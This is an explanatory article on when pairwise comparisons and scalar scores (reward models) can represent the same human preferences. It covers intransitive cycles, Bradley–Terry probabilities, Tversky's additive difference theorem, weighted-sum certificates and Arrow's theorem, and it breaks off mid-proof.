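# Consistency between pairwise and scalar models of human preference

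## Two ways to model what people prefer

A preference model is a rule that predicts which of several options people would rather have. Psychologists and economists use such models to study how people choose cars, jobs and gambles, and analysts use them to help committees weigh applicants or bids. AI developers show people two responses from a language model, ask which is better, and fit a preference model to the answers. They then train the language model towards responses that the preference model scores highly.

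A pairwise model takes two options and predicts which one people will prefer, or the probability that they will prefer it. A scalar model gives each option a number and ranks the options from highest to lowest. In AI training, it is called a reward model. The two kinds of model can disagree, as a hiring example shows. An employer scores three applicants from 1 to 3 on each of three criteria.

| Applicant | Skill | Experience | References | Sum |
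|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Suppose she compares the applicants two at a time and prefers whoever is ahead on more of the three criteria. A is ahead of B on skill and references, B is ahead of C on skill and experience, and C is ahead of A on experience and references. So she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

Now suppose she uses a weighted sum, the simplest scalar model, which multiplies each criterion's mark by a fixed weight and adds the results. Equal weights produce a three-way tie. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 break the tie, giving A 2.2, B 2.1 and C 1.7. That ranking matches the criterion count for A against B and for B against C, but not for A against C, where it puts A first. No choice of weights can match all three results, because if A's total is above B's and B's is above C's, then A's is above C's.

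Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, described scoring and comparing as horizontal and vertical readings of a table with a row for each option and a column for each criterion. People who score total each row and compare the totals, while people who compare find the difference between the options in each column and then combine the differences. He expected people to score when they meet the options one at a time, as when political candidates give separate speeches, and to compare when they meet the criteria one at a time, as in a debate that goes issue by issue. He also thought the vertical reading was easier, because both entries in a column are in the same units.

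### Collecting comparisons, optimising scores

An employer who wants a weighted sum could state her weights, but people find this hard in practice, as Hüllermeier and Słowiński (2024) explain in *Preference learning and multiple criteria decision aiding*. The weights fix how much extra experience makes up for one point less of skill, and this rate has to stay the same across the whole range of marks. Analysts therefore often ask for example decisions, such as "I would take A over B", and fit the model to those.

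Comparisons can also be quicker and less noisy than ratings. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven tasks with 100 online workers each, randomly assigning each worker to give numbers or compare pairs. They then converted the numbers into comparisons so that they could measure both groups' errors in the same way. Direct comparison was faster and had a lower error rate in all seven tasks. Its error rate was 17% for distances between cities and 6% for the areas of circles, against 46% and 18% for the converted numbers. In the spelling task, the median worker took 144 seconds to compare pairs and 525 seconds to give numbers.

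Most of those tasks had a correct answer, though, which preferences usually lack. For the two that did not, rating product taglines and rating search results, Shah and colleagues could only measure how often workers disagreed with each other. The gaps were modest, at 29% against 31% for taglines and 22% against 27% for search results. A comparison also carries only one bit of information, while a mark out of 100 can carry several. According to their analysis, comparisons are better only where the noise in each one is low enough to make up for the lost information.

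Scores are easier to use once the judgements have been collected. To rank 100 candidate responses, a scalar model needs 100 evaluations. A pairwise model that checks every pair needs 4,950, and the number grows with the square of the list's length, which *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) calls prohibitive. A single number is also a convenient target for training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method for fitting language models to human preferences, therefore uses both forms of data. Developers collect comparisons, use them to fit a reward model that scores responses, and train the language model to earn high scores. Any disagreement between the two forms arises when the comparisons are converted into scores.

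### When a score exists

Preferences are transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. A cycle is a set of preferences in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or a longer loop of the same kind. The employer's method of counting criteria produces a cycle.

A score can reproduce a finite set of strict preferences if and only if the preferences contain no cycle. The hiring example shows why a cycle rules out a score. Conversely, if there are finitely many options and no cycle, moving repeatedly from an option to one that beats it must end at an option that nothing beats. That option gets the highest score, and the process repeats with the rest. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove the result for reward models in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, assuming that no pair splits people exactly in half. They also show that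 any longer cycle then contains a cycle of three, so checking every triple is enough.

The score in this theorem can be any list of numbers in the right order. A weighted sum is more restrictive because it has to produce those numbers from the criteria. For example, an employer marks three applicants on skill and experience only: P = (3,1), Q = (1,3) and R = (2,2). She likes balance, so she prefers R to P and P to Q. There is no cycle, and scores of 3, 2 and 1 for R, P and Q reproduce her preferences. But R lies halfway between P and Q, so every weighted sum puts R's total halfway between theirs, and R can never score higher than both. The employer's rate of exchange between skill and experience varies, since she gives up a point of skill for a point of experience when moving from P to R but refuses the same trade when moving from R to Q.

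An additive model can represent her preferences because it passes each criterion's mark through its own value function before adding. A function that rises steeply and then flattens, such as a square root, rewards balance, and a slightly larger weight on skill then puts P ahead of Q. But additive models can't represent every set of preferences that is free of cycles. If a diner wants white wine with fish and red wine with steak, her preferences contain no cycle, but no fixed pair of values for white and red gives the right choice for both dishes.

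### Adding probabilities

People who face the same choice twice do not always choose the same way. Tversky therefore counted a person as preferring A to B when the person picks A more than half the time, and asked whether that relation is transitive, a condition called weak stochastic transitivity. The stricter condition, strong stochastic transitivity, requires that when people pick A over B and B over C at least half the time each, they pick A over C at a rate no lower than the larger of those two rates. If people pick A over B 70% of the time, B over C 80% of the time, and A over C 60% of the time, their choices satisfy only the weak condition, because the strong one requires them to pick A over C at least 80% of the time.

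The usual bridge from scores to probabilities is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two options, then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Let A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0. A beats B with probability 0.73, B beats C with the same probability, and A beats C with probability 0.88. These probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves them unchanged. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against treating a raw reward as an absolute measure of value. The model always satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, and therefore also weak stochastic transitivity.

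One way to derive the Bradley-Terry formula is to assume that each rater adds a personal bias to each option's true score and picks the option with the higher total. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) show in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that the formula follows if the difference between the two biases has a logistic distribution. If the difference has a standard normal distribution instead, the higher-scoring option is still favored, but a score difference of 1 gives it a 0.84 probability of being picked rather than 0.73.

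### What it means for the models to agree

A pairwise model and a scalar model can agree in three senses: they may pick the same winner in every pair, give the same choice probabilities, or select the same option overall even if they disagree about the others. A claim that they are consistent means little unless it specifies the sense.

A scalar model can predict the more frequent choice in every pair and still get the probabilities wrong. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes a hypothetical thesis adviser who picks meeting place A over B on 90% of occasions, B over C on 90%, and A over C on 70%. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C predict the more frequent choice in each pair, but no Bradley–Terry scores match all three probabilities. Under Bradley–Terry, odds of 9 to 1 for A over B and 9 to 1 for B over C imply odds of 81 to 1 for A over C, or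 98.8%. The example also violates strong stochastic transitivity, but satisfying that condition would not be sufficient. If the adviser picked A over C on 95% of occasions, the probabilities would satisfy it and still not fit Bradley–Terry.

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, because any transformation that preserves their order leaves the best one at the top. This is correct for picking the best from a list of candidates, but less secure when training maximises an average reward, as the standard objective does. One system might always give middling responses while another alternates between excellent and poor ones. Stretching the top of the reward scale can change which has the higher average without changing the order of any two responses.

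A pairwise model and a scalar model can agree on the final choice even when they disagree on other comparisons. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses. The first three form a cycle, and the fourth beats each of them with between 51% and 53% of the preferences. No scalar model can reproduce all six pairwise preferences, but one that scores the fourth response highest still selects the response that wins every comparison.

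The hiring example has no such option, and the pairwise rule does not settle on a choice. If the employer compares A with B first and then compares the winner with C, C gets the job. A gets it if she starts with B and C, and B gets it if she starts with A and C, so the candidate left out of the first comparison always wins. Tversky considered this dependence on the order of the pairs undesirable in any decision rule.

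*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends testing a reward model on pairwise accuracy, calibration and downstream behaviour. These tests correspond closely to the three senses, and a model that does well on the first may not do well on the other two.

### Where cycles come from

A cycle in the data can come from one person's way of comparing, from random error, or from pooling several people or criteria.

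Tversky illustrates the first with an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable. She ignores differences of up to 3 IQ points and in those cases chooses the more experienced applicant. Suppose three applicants have scores of 120, 123 and 126 and six, four and two years of experience, respectively. She prefers the applicant who scored 120 to the one who scored 123, and the one who scored 123 to the one who scored 126, because of their experience. But she prefers the one who scored 126 to the one who scored 120, because their scores differ by 6 points, so her preferences form a cycle. Each decision is sensible, and a theorem in the same paper establishes which rules of this kind can avoid cycles.

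Random error produces cycles without any such rule. Three comparisons among three options have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, so someone who flips a coin for every comparison will produce a cycle a quarter of the time. Careful raters also produce cycles. If a rater's choices exactly follow a Bradley–Terry model with scores of 2, 1 and 0, a single round of three comparisons will be cyclic about 13% of the time. Random errors produce cycles in both directions equally often, whereas a rule like the employer's favors one direction. Repeating each comparison many times helps to tell the two apart.

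Repetition does not remove the effect of pooling. In the hiring table, the applicants rank A, B, C on skill; B, C, A on experience; and C, A, B on references. If three equal groups of voters held these rankings, the result would be Condorcet's paradox, in which every voter's ranking is transitive but two-thirds majorities form a cycle. Pooled comparisons in AI training can have the same structure. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a reward model fitted to many people's comparisons does not recover a neutral "human preference"; its scores depend partly on how developers sampled and combined the labels.

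Pooling can even happen within one person. Regenwetter and colleagues describe a second adviser, who always picks the place nearest to where she has just taught, and who teaches in a different building on each of three days. Her ranking is transitive every day, but over the week she picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each on two occasions out of three. This violates weak stochastic transitivity, and her student suspects her of being irrational.

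The adviser with rates of 90%, 90% and 70% has no cycle in his totals, but he cannot be choosing in this way unless he sometimes makes mistakes. If he ranks A over B on 90% of days and B over C on 90%, he does both on at least 80% of days. A transitive ranking puts A over C on all of those days, so his rate for A over C should be at least 80%, but it is 70%.

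## When comparing criterion by criterion gives the same answers as a weighted sum

The employer in the hiring example got a cycle by counting the criteria on which each applicant was ahead. Other ways of comparing applicants criterion by criterion never produce a cycle, and some of them always agree with a weighted sum. Tversky identified which ones do, based on how they trade a large difference on one criterion against small differences on others.

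### The two models as formulas

Let an option x have marks x₁, x₂, …, xₙ on n criteria. An additive model adds the subjective values that its value functions uᵢ give to these marks:

u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ).

A weighted sum is the special case in which every value function is linear.

An additive difference model uses the same values but subtracts before it adds. On each criterion it takes the difference δᵢ = uᵢ(xᵢ) − uᵢ(yᵢ) and passes it through a difference function φᵢ. Option x beats option y if

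φ₁(δ₁) + φ₂(δ₂) + … + φₙ(δₙ) > 0.

Tversky assumes that each difference function is continuous and increasing, and that φᵢ(−δ) = −φᵢ(δ). The last condition means that a lead for x counts for x exactly as much as it counts against y.

The additive model matches reading a table horizontally, one option at a time, and the additive difference model matches reading it vertically, one criterion at a time. Reading vertically allows shortcuts. For example, a house buyer may decide that one house's better style cancels the other's better location, and then she only has to decide whether the larger house is worth the extra money.

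The two readings lead to identical choices when every difference function is linear, so that φᵢ(δ) = tᵢδ, because adding up the weighted differences then gives the same result as subtracting one weighted total from the other. In that case, someone who sees only the choices can't tell which way the person read the table.

Both models allow curves, but only a curved difference function can cause cycles. It changes what a gap between two options is worth. A curved value function changes what a mark is worth, and can reward balance, as the square root did in the earlier example.

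### Three difference functions on the hiring table

If the marks in the hiring table are the subjective values, A leads B by 1 on skill and by 1 on references, and trails by 2 on experience. B also has two leads of 1 and one deficit of 2 against C, and so does C against A. If the employer uses the same difference function on all three criteria, the three comparisons must come out the same way.

| Difference function | Worth of a lead of 1 | Worth of a lead of 2 | Total for A over B, B over C and C over A | Result |
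|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root, keeping the sign | 1 | 1.41 | 1 + 1 − 1.41 = 0.59 | A beats B, B beats C, C beats A |
| Linear | 1 | 2 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | Three-way tie |
| Square, keeping the sign | 1 | 4 | 1 + 1 − 4 = −2 | B beats A, C beats B, A beats C |

Taking the square root of each lead makes two leads of 1 outweigh one lead of 2, while squaring makes the single lead of 2 win and reverses the cycle. The employer's method of counting criteria is an extreme version of the square root, because it gives every lead the same weight whatever its size.

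Tversky pointed out that choices can form cycles even when people attend to every criterion and use all the information. For example, an employer who uses the square root or the square of each difference still counts every difference in every comparison. Most earlier explanations of intransitive choice had assumed that people shift their attention between criteria and ignore some of the information.

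### Tversky's theorem

Suppose that someone's choices follow an additive difference model, and count only the criteria on which the options vary. Tversky proved the following:

- With three or more criteria, her preferences are transitive if and only if every difference function is linear, that is, φᵢ(δ) = tᵢδ for some positive tᵢ.
- With two criteria, they are transitive if and only if φ₁(δ) = φ₂(tδ) for some positive t, which means that the two functions match after a change of unit.
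- With one criterion, they are always transitive.

The case of one criterion is simple, because an increasing difference function always favors the option with the higher value.

The proof for two criteria uses exact ties. Suppose a skill lead of a offsets an experience lead of b, so that φ₁(a) = φ₂(b). A first applicant then ties with a second whose skill is lower by a and whose experience is higher by b. The second ties with a third who differs from them in the same way. By transitivity, the first and third also tie, so φ₁(2a) = φ₂(2b). Longer chains extend this to every whole multiple of a and b, a similar argument covers fractions, and continuity covers the remaining values. Therefore φ₁(x) = φ₂(tx), with t = b/a.

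With three criteria, the same argument applies to any two of them while the third stays level. After a change of units, one function φ therefore serves for all three. Now compare three applicants:

1. The first leads the second by a on skill and trails by a on references. They tie.
2. The second leads the third by b on experience and trails by b on references. They tie too.
3. The first therefore leads the third by a on skill and b on experience, and trails by a + b on references. Transitivity requires another tie, so φ(a) + φ(b) = φ(a + b).

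The only continuous functions that satisfy this equation for all a and b are linear. In the hiring table, a and b are both 1. The square root fails there because √1 + √1 is 2, while √2 is about 1.41. The square fails because 1² + 1² is 2, while 2² is 4. Tversky derives the same equation in his appendix with slightly longer algebra.

When the equation fails, there are two ties and a strict preference, which small changes can turn into a cycle of strict preferences. If x ties with y, y ties with z, and x beats z, we can improve y until it just beats x, and then improve z until it just beats y. If the improvements are small enough, x still beats z.

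### Why two criteria are a special case

With two criteria, curved difference functions can agree with a weighted sum in every comparison. If φ₁(δ) = φ₂(tδ), then x beats y when φ₂(tδ₁) + φ₂(δ₂) is positive. Because φ₂ is increasing and treats leads and deficits symmetrically, this happens exactly when tδ₁ + δ₂ is positive. So x wins whenever it has the higher value of

t·u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂),

which is a weighted sum of the subjective values. An employer who looks only at skill and experience could use the square root, the linear function or the square on both, and she would pick the same applicant each time.

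The employer's choice probabilities could still differ from those of a weighted sum. Tversky extended both the criterion-by-criterion model and the weighted sum by making the probability of choosing x over y an increasing function of the total. Take three applicants with marks K = (3,1), L = (0,3) and M = (2,0), and suppose the employer uses the signed square of the difference on each criterion. The totals are 5 for K over L, 5 for L over M, and 2 for K over M. If the logistic function turns totals into probabilities, she picks K over L 99% of the time and L over M 99% of the time, but K over M only 88% of the time.

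An equally weighted sum gives K, L and M scores of 4, 3 and 2, so it predicts the more frequent choice in every pair. But the probabilities violate strong stochastic transitivity, so no Bradley–Terry model can fit them. This can't happen with three or more criteria, because weak stochastic transitivity then forces the difference functions to be linear, and linear functions guarantee strong stochastic transitivity. Tversky found this result somewhat surprising.

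### A threshold on one criterion

The employer who ignored IQ differences of up to 3 points was using a rule that Tversky calls a lexicographic semiorder. "Lexicographic" means she consults the criteria in order of priority, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then second. A semiorder is an ordering that ignores differences below some threshold.

In general terms, let e be the threshold on criterion I, with criterion II deciding whenever the difference is no larger than that.

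| Option | Criterion I | Criterion II |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2e | 6e |
| y | 3e | 4e |
| z | 4e | 2e |

As with the IQ scores, x beats y and y beats z on criterion II, but z beats x on criterion I.

This rule is a limiting case of the additive difference model. Its difference function on criterion I is zero up to e and then jumps to a value large enough to decide the comparison. The theorem doesn't cover this function, which is neither continuous nor strictly increasing, but smoother functions give the same cycle. For example, if e is 1 and differences on criterion I are cubed while those on criterion II are left unchanged, then x beats y by 2 − 1 = 1, y beats z by the same margin, and z beats x by 8 − 4 = 4. No change of unit makes the cubic function match the linear one, so the condition for two criteria fails.

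Tversky used this rule to design the options in his experiments, and he thought people also followed it outside the laboratory. He describes a car buyer who plans to buy the simplest model for $2,089. The salesman offers power steering, which raises the price to $2,167, then a radio for $47 and power brakes for $64. Each addition seems small next to the price of the car, so the buyer keeps accepting extras until the price reaches $2,593. He may then prefer the simplest model again, because he would not pay $504 for all the extras together.

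A threshold does not always lead to cycles. *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, by Bouyssou and Pirlot, describes a model in which x beats y only if its total is higher by more than some amount ε. Someone who follows this model can be indifferent between neighboring cups in a long row of coffees, each with slightly more sugar than the last, and still prefer one end of the row to the other. Her indifference is not transitive, but her strict preferences are. If x beats y by more than ε and y beats z by more than ε, then x beats z by more than 2ε. The car buyer's threshold, by contrast, applies only to the price, and the extras decide whenever the price difference falls below it.

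### Small sets of options can hide the cycles

The theorem assumes that differences can take any value in a continuous range, because its proof relies on applicants whose leads and deficits balance exactly. A short list may contain no such applicants. For example, if C's mark for references in the hiring table drops from 3 to 2 and the employer uses the square-root difference function, A still beats B by 0.59, B now beats C by 1, and A beats C by 0.41. She therefore ranks them A, B, C, and a weighted sum with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives the same order.

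Transitive choices among a few options are weak evidence that someone's difference functions are linear. If a function is curved, a cycle exists somewhere in the full range of possible options, but Tversky thought experimenters would have great difficulty finding it without knowing the shape of the curve.

### Transitive preferences that no weights can fit

The theorem applies to people who follow an additive difference model. Other people's transitive preferences may not fit a weighted sum, as with the employer who liked balance. For another example, suppose someone scores four options on two criteria as a = (1,0), b = (0,1), c = (5,6) and d = (6,5), and ranks them c, d, a, b from best to worst. Preferring a to b requires a larger weight on the first criterion, but preferring c to d requires a larger weight on the second, so no fixed weights can produce this ranking.

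An additive model can represent these preferences. If the value of the first criterion is the square root of its mark and the value of the second is half its mark, the totals for c, d, a and b are 5.24, 4.95, 1 and 0.5. An extra point on the first criterion is then worth more than one on the second when the mark on the first is low, and less when it is high.

### Testing for weights with a linear programme

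Every preference for an option x over an option y puts a condition on the weights:

w₁(x₁ − y₁) + w₂(x₂ − y₂) + … + wₙ(xₙ − yₙ) > 0.

A linear programme, an optimisation problem in which the quantity to maximise and all the constraints are linear, can check all such conditions at once. Solving it gives non-negative weights that sum to 1 and make the smallest of these weighted differences as large as possible. If that smallest difference is positive, the weights reproduce every preference; otherwise, no weights do.

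If no suitable weights exist, the programme supplies a proof, called a certificate. The certificate gives each preference a non-negative multiplier, and at least one multiplier is positive. When each difference x − y is multiplied by its multiplier and the results are added, the total is zero or less on every criterion. Suitable weights would make the weighted sum of each difference positive, so the weighted sum of the total would also be positive. That is impossible with non-negative weights, because the total is not positive on any criterion.

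| Preferences | Differences | Multipliers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b, c over d | (1,−1), (−1,1) | 1, 1 | (0,0) |
| R = (2,2) over P = (3,1), P over Q = (1,3) | (−1,1), (2,−2) | 2, 1 | (0,0) |
| A over B, B over C, C over A | (1,−2,1), (1,1,−2), (−2,1,1) | 1, 1, 1 | (0,0,0) |

The second row is the employer who liked balance in the earlier example, and the third is the hiring cycle. Differences around a cycle always cancel, so every cycle gives a certificate. The first two rows show that certificates also exist without cycles, so checking for transitivity is not enough.

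Hüllermeier and Słowiński describe the same problem as a machine learning task. Each preference for x over y provides a positive training example, x − y, and a negative one, y − x. Fitting the weights then means training a linear classifier to separate the two. An ordinary classifier may return negative weights, so an analyst who wants higher marks to always help an option has to rule them out.

### Fitting value functions to a ranking

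The same approach works for additive models, because an option's total is still a sum of unknown numbers. In the hiring table, these are the values of scores of 1, 2 and 3 on each criterion. Analysts call the search for value functions that reproduce a person's ranking ordinal regression. The best-known method is UTA, short for *utilité additive*, which Jacquet-Lagrèze and Siskos published in 1982.

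*Ordinal regression revisited* (Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński, 2008) describes how to infer value functions from a decision maker's ranking of a few options she knows well. The method assumes that each value function is piecewise linear and never falls as marks rise. It sets the value of the worst mark on each criterion to 0 and makes the values of the best marks sum to 1. It then adds error terms to each option's total and finds the value functions that reproduce her ranking with the smallest errors.

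An additive model of this form fits if and only if the errors are zero. When none fits, the cause may be the method's assumptions rather than her preferences. Greco and colleagues suggest using more pieces for the value functions, asking her to reconsider her ranking, or accepting a function that comes close. Bouyssou and Pirlot add that redefining the criteria may help. They also warn that the solution with the smallest total error may not get the fewest comparisons wrong.

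When one model fits, infinitely many others usually do too, so Greco and colleagues consider all of them. They call a preference necessary if it holds under every compatible value function, and possible if it holds under at least one. Suppose an employer uses a weighted sum and prefers an applicant with marks of (3,1) for skill and experience to one with (1,3). This shows only that skill has more than half the weight. Every such weight puts (3,2) above (2,3), so that preference is necessary. But (2,1) beats (1,3) only if skill has more than two-thirds of the weight, so either order is possible. Each further comparison from the employer can narrow the range of weights.

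Asking an employer how important each criterion is would not determine her weights. Bouyssou and Pirlot call setting weights this way a common but critical mistake, because a weight depends on the units of its criterion. If she switches from recording experience in years to recording it in months, she has to divide its weight by 12 to keep the same ranking, even though experience matters to her as much as before.

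### Options that no weighted sum can choose

A weighted sum can also rule out a reasonable option whatever its weights. Suppose three applicants have marks of (10,0), (0,10) and (4,4) for skill and experience. The third applicant, a generalist, has more experience than the first and more skill than the second, so neither specialist is at least as good on both criteria. With a weight of w on skill and 1 − w on experience, the specialists score 10w and 10(1 − w), and the generalist scores 4. As w rises past one half, the choice switches from the second applicant to the first, but the generalist is never chosen because at least one specialist always scores 5 or more.

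The certificate shows why, because the generalist's differences from the specialists, (−6,4) and (4,−6), sum to (−2,−2). Equivalently, the average of the two specialists is (5,5), which beats the generalist's (4,4) on both criteria. In general, some set of non-negative weights puts an option alone in first place if and only if no average of the other options, whether weighted equally or not, is at least as good on every criterion. An employer can't hire the average of two people, so that average's higher scores are a poor reason to exclude the generalist.

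Curved value functions solve the problem. If the value of a mark is its square root, each specialist scores 3.16 and the generalist scores 4. Similarly, value functions can be chosen to rank any undominated option in a finite set first, as long as no other option has identical marks. Each function rises steeply at that option's own mark and only slightly elsewhere. Every other option has a lower mark on at least one criterion, so it misses the steep rise there and gets a lower total.

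The generalist loses to both specialists even with curved difference functions, if the function is the same on both criteria. She trails each specialist by 6 on one criterion and leads by 4 on the other, and any increasing difference function makes 6 count for more than 4.

### Conditions for an additive model

Conjoint measurement theory describes when a numerical model fits preferences among options with several criteria, and how to find the numbers. Its main method uses a fixed step on one criterion to mark off steps of equal value on another, much like measuring a table by laying a ruler end to end.

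Bouyssou, Marchant and colleagues (2015), in *Modelling Preferences*, illustrate this with a student who is choosing a sports car. They use a price increase from €16,500 to €17,500 as the unit of value. The analyst asks what improvement in acceleration, starting from a time of 29.5 seconds, would be just worth that increase. If the student answers 29.2 seconds, the analyst repeats the question starting from 29.2, and so on, and gets answers of 28.9, 28.7, 28.5, 28.3 and 28.1. Each step is worth the same price increase, so the steps have equal value, although the later ones are shorter. Going the other way from 29.5, the answers are 30 and 31 seconds. An improvement from 31 to 30 seconds is therefore worth the same to him as one from 28.9 to 28.7, so his value function is curved.

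This procedure works only if his preferences are transitive, he can compare any two options, and his preferences satisfy independence, which means that a mark shared by two options can't affect which one he prefers. The diner who matches her wine to her dish violates independence. So does anyone who judges options by their worst mark. Judged this way, a schedule with marks of (0.6, 0.7) is better than one with marks of (0.6, 0.5), but the two tie if their shared mark falls to 0.3.

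Solvability requires enough intermediate marks for exact ties. If a car is better than another at one price and worse at a higher price, the two must be equally good at some price in between. Bouyssou and Pirlot distinguish this from the stronger condition that a tie always exists. The weaker condition allows for a firm that would refuse to invest in cocaine at any profit. The Archimedean condition ensures that enough equal steps will pass any given mark, so no mark is infinitely better than another.

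With three or more criteria that matter to the person, these conditions guarantee an additive model. With only two, the guarantee also needs a cancellation condition: if (p,q) ties with (r,s), and (r,t) ties with (v,q), then (p,t) must tie with (v,s). Every additive model satisfies this condition, because adding the equations for the first two ties and cancelling the terms for r and q gives the third. In either case, the value functions are unique, except that the analyst can choose a zero point for each criterion and a common unit for all of them.

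Real sets of options are often too small for exact ties, and then independence and transitivity are not enough. Bouyssou and Pirlot give an example with nine options. In marks of 1 to 3 on two criteria, the ranking is (3,3), (2,3), (3,2), (3,1), (2,2), (1,3), (1,2), (2,1), (1,1). It is transitive and satisfies independence, but four of its comparisons can't all hold in an additive model:

- (3,1) beats (2,2)
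- (2,2) beats (1,3)
- (1,2) beats (2,1)
- (2,3) beats (3,2)

On the first criterion, the four winners have marks of 3, 2, 1 and 2, and the losers have 2, 1, 2 and 3. On the second, the winners have 1, 2, 2 and 3, and the losers have 2, 3, 1 and 2. On each criterion, the two groups have the same four marks in a different order, so any value functions give both groups the same total. No value functions can therefore score every winner above the loser it beat, because that would make the winners' total higher.

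For a finite set, an additive model exists if and only if the person can compare every pair and no list of comparisons leads to a contradiction of this kind. Checking lists only up to some fixed length is not enough for all finite sets. A linear programme can test all the inequalities for a given set together, which avoids searching through the lists.

### Models that give up transitivity

Analysts who want to allow cycles can relax the additive difference model further. Bouyssou and Pirlot describe one version that replaces φᵢ(uᵢ(xᵢ) − uᵢ(yᵢ)) with any function pᵢ(xᵢ, yᵢ) of the two marks, and still adds the results. The preference between marks of 3 and 1 then need not depend on a subtraction of two values. Their own models drop the addition as well:

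x is at least as good as y if and only if G(p₁(x₁, y₁), …, pₙ(xₙ, yₙ)) ≥ 0.

If G could be any function, this model would fit every possible set of preferences over a finite set of options, so it would predict nothing. Bouyssou and colleagues explain that for G never to fall when x's advantage on a criterion grows, it must be possible to rank pairs of marks on each criterion by how strongly they favor the first option. For example, if replacing a skill comparison of 3 against 1 with 2 against 1 overturns a preference for some pair of applicants, the opposite replacement must never overturn a preference for any other pair. A second condition makes the comparison of 1 against 3 the mirror image of 3 against 1.

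This freedom makes the models harder to use. An analyst fitting an additive model to a criterion with ten possible marks has to place those ten marks on a scale. With these models, she has to rank 100 ordered pairs of marks, or about half as many if the mirror condition holds. The functions are also far from unique, and Bouyssou and Pirlot concede that their results give no direct guidance on how to estimate them.

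One simple member of this family needs almost no estimation. Let pᵢ be 1 if x is ahead on criterion i, −1 if it is behind and 0 if the two are tied, and let G be the sum of the pᵢ. This is a majority vote among the criteria, the same rule that produced the employer's cycle.

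## What voting among criteria can and cannot deliver

With a majority vote among the criteria, the employer only has to know who is ahead on each one. She doesn't have to set weights or decide how much experience makes up for a point of skill. The method treats each criterion as a voter who ranks the applicants, so the mathematics of elections applies to it.

The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that majority votes can form a cycle even if every voter has a transitive ranking, as the three rankings in the hiring table illustrate. Nurmi, in *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences*, gives three universities the same pattern of rankings on research, teaching and external impact. He argues that someone who considers the three criteria about equally important can reasonably have cyclic preferences.

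Requiring a larger majority of criteria does not prevent cycles. Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988), in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, consider a person who prefers one option to another if it is ahead on at least 11 of 12 criteria. With twelve options, a cycle can arise if the first criterion ranks them from 1 to 12 and each later criterion moves the top option of the previous ranking to the bottom. Option 1 is then ahead of option 2 on 11 criteria, option 2 is ahead of option 3 on 11, and so on up to option 12, which is ahead of option 1 on 11.

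### One person choosing among three partners

The mathematician Kenneth May looked for this pattern in individual choices. He asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time.

| Candidate | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| B | Intelligent | Very good looking | Poor |
| C | Fairly intelligent | Good looking | Rich |

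Candidate A is ahead of candidate B on intelligence and wealth, B is ahead of candidate C on intelligence and looks, and C is ahead of A on looks and wealth. A majority vote among these criteria therefore predicts a cycle in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. According to Bar-Hillel and Margalit, 17 of 62 students made cyclic choices, and all 17 followed this predicted cycle. The other 45 had transitive preferences, and 21 of them ranked the candidates from most to least intelligent.

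The number of cycles, 17, is weak evidence on its own, because 62 students flipping coins would have produced 15 or 16. The direction is much stronger evidence, because all 17 went the predicted way, and the chance of that happening at random is about 1 in 131,000.

In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) concluded that utility theory cannot reflect people's preferences, even approximately, in many economic situations. That seems too strong for a study in which nearly three-quarters of the students had a transitive ranking. Bar-Hillel and Margalit note that May ran the study rather informally and that the choices were hypothetical. They add that people can trade one criterion off against another, and are more inclined to do so once they notice a cycle. Later evidence against May's conclusion comes from Wang, He and He's *Transitive Mate Preferences*,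 in which participants chose repeatedly between pairs of potential partners. Four transitive models explained their choices better than four models that allow cycles.

### Arrow's theorem for criteria

Majority voting is only one way to combine rankings, so an employer might hope that a better rule exists. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every rule of this kind violates at least one of a few plausible conditions. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, apply his theorem to AI benchmarks, where metrics such as accuracy and speed take the place of voters. For an employer with at least three applicants and two criteria, the conditions are:

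- Universal domain: the rule gives an answer for every possible combination of rankings on the criteria.
- Ordering: the answer is a transitive ranking of all the applicants, possibly with ties.
- Weak Pareto: an applicant who is ahead of another on every criterion ranks higher overall.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of two applicants depends only on which of them is ahead on each criterion. The other applicants make no difference, and neither does the size of a lead.
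- Non-dictatorship: there is no criterion on which being ahead always guarantees a higher overall rank.

No rule satisfies all five. Majority voting satisfies every condition except ordering.

The proof shows that any rule satisfying the first four conditions has a dictator. A group of criteria is decisive if an applicant who is ahead on all of them ranks higher regardless of the other criteria. Weak Pareto implies that skill, experience and references are decisive together. The rest of the proof shrinks this group to a single criterion.

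1. Suppose that skill and experience are decisive together. Take the rankings from the hiring table, which are A, B, C on skill; B, C, A on experience; and C, A, B on references. B is ahead of C on both skill and experience, so B ranks above C.
2. If B also ranks above A, experience has outweighed the other two criteria, because A is ahead of B on both of them. If B does not rank above A, then A ranks at least as high as B and therefore above C. In that case skill has outweighed the other two.
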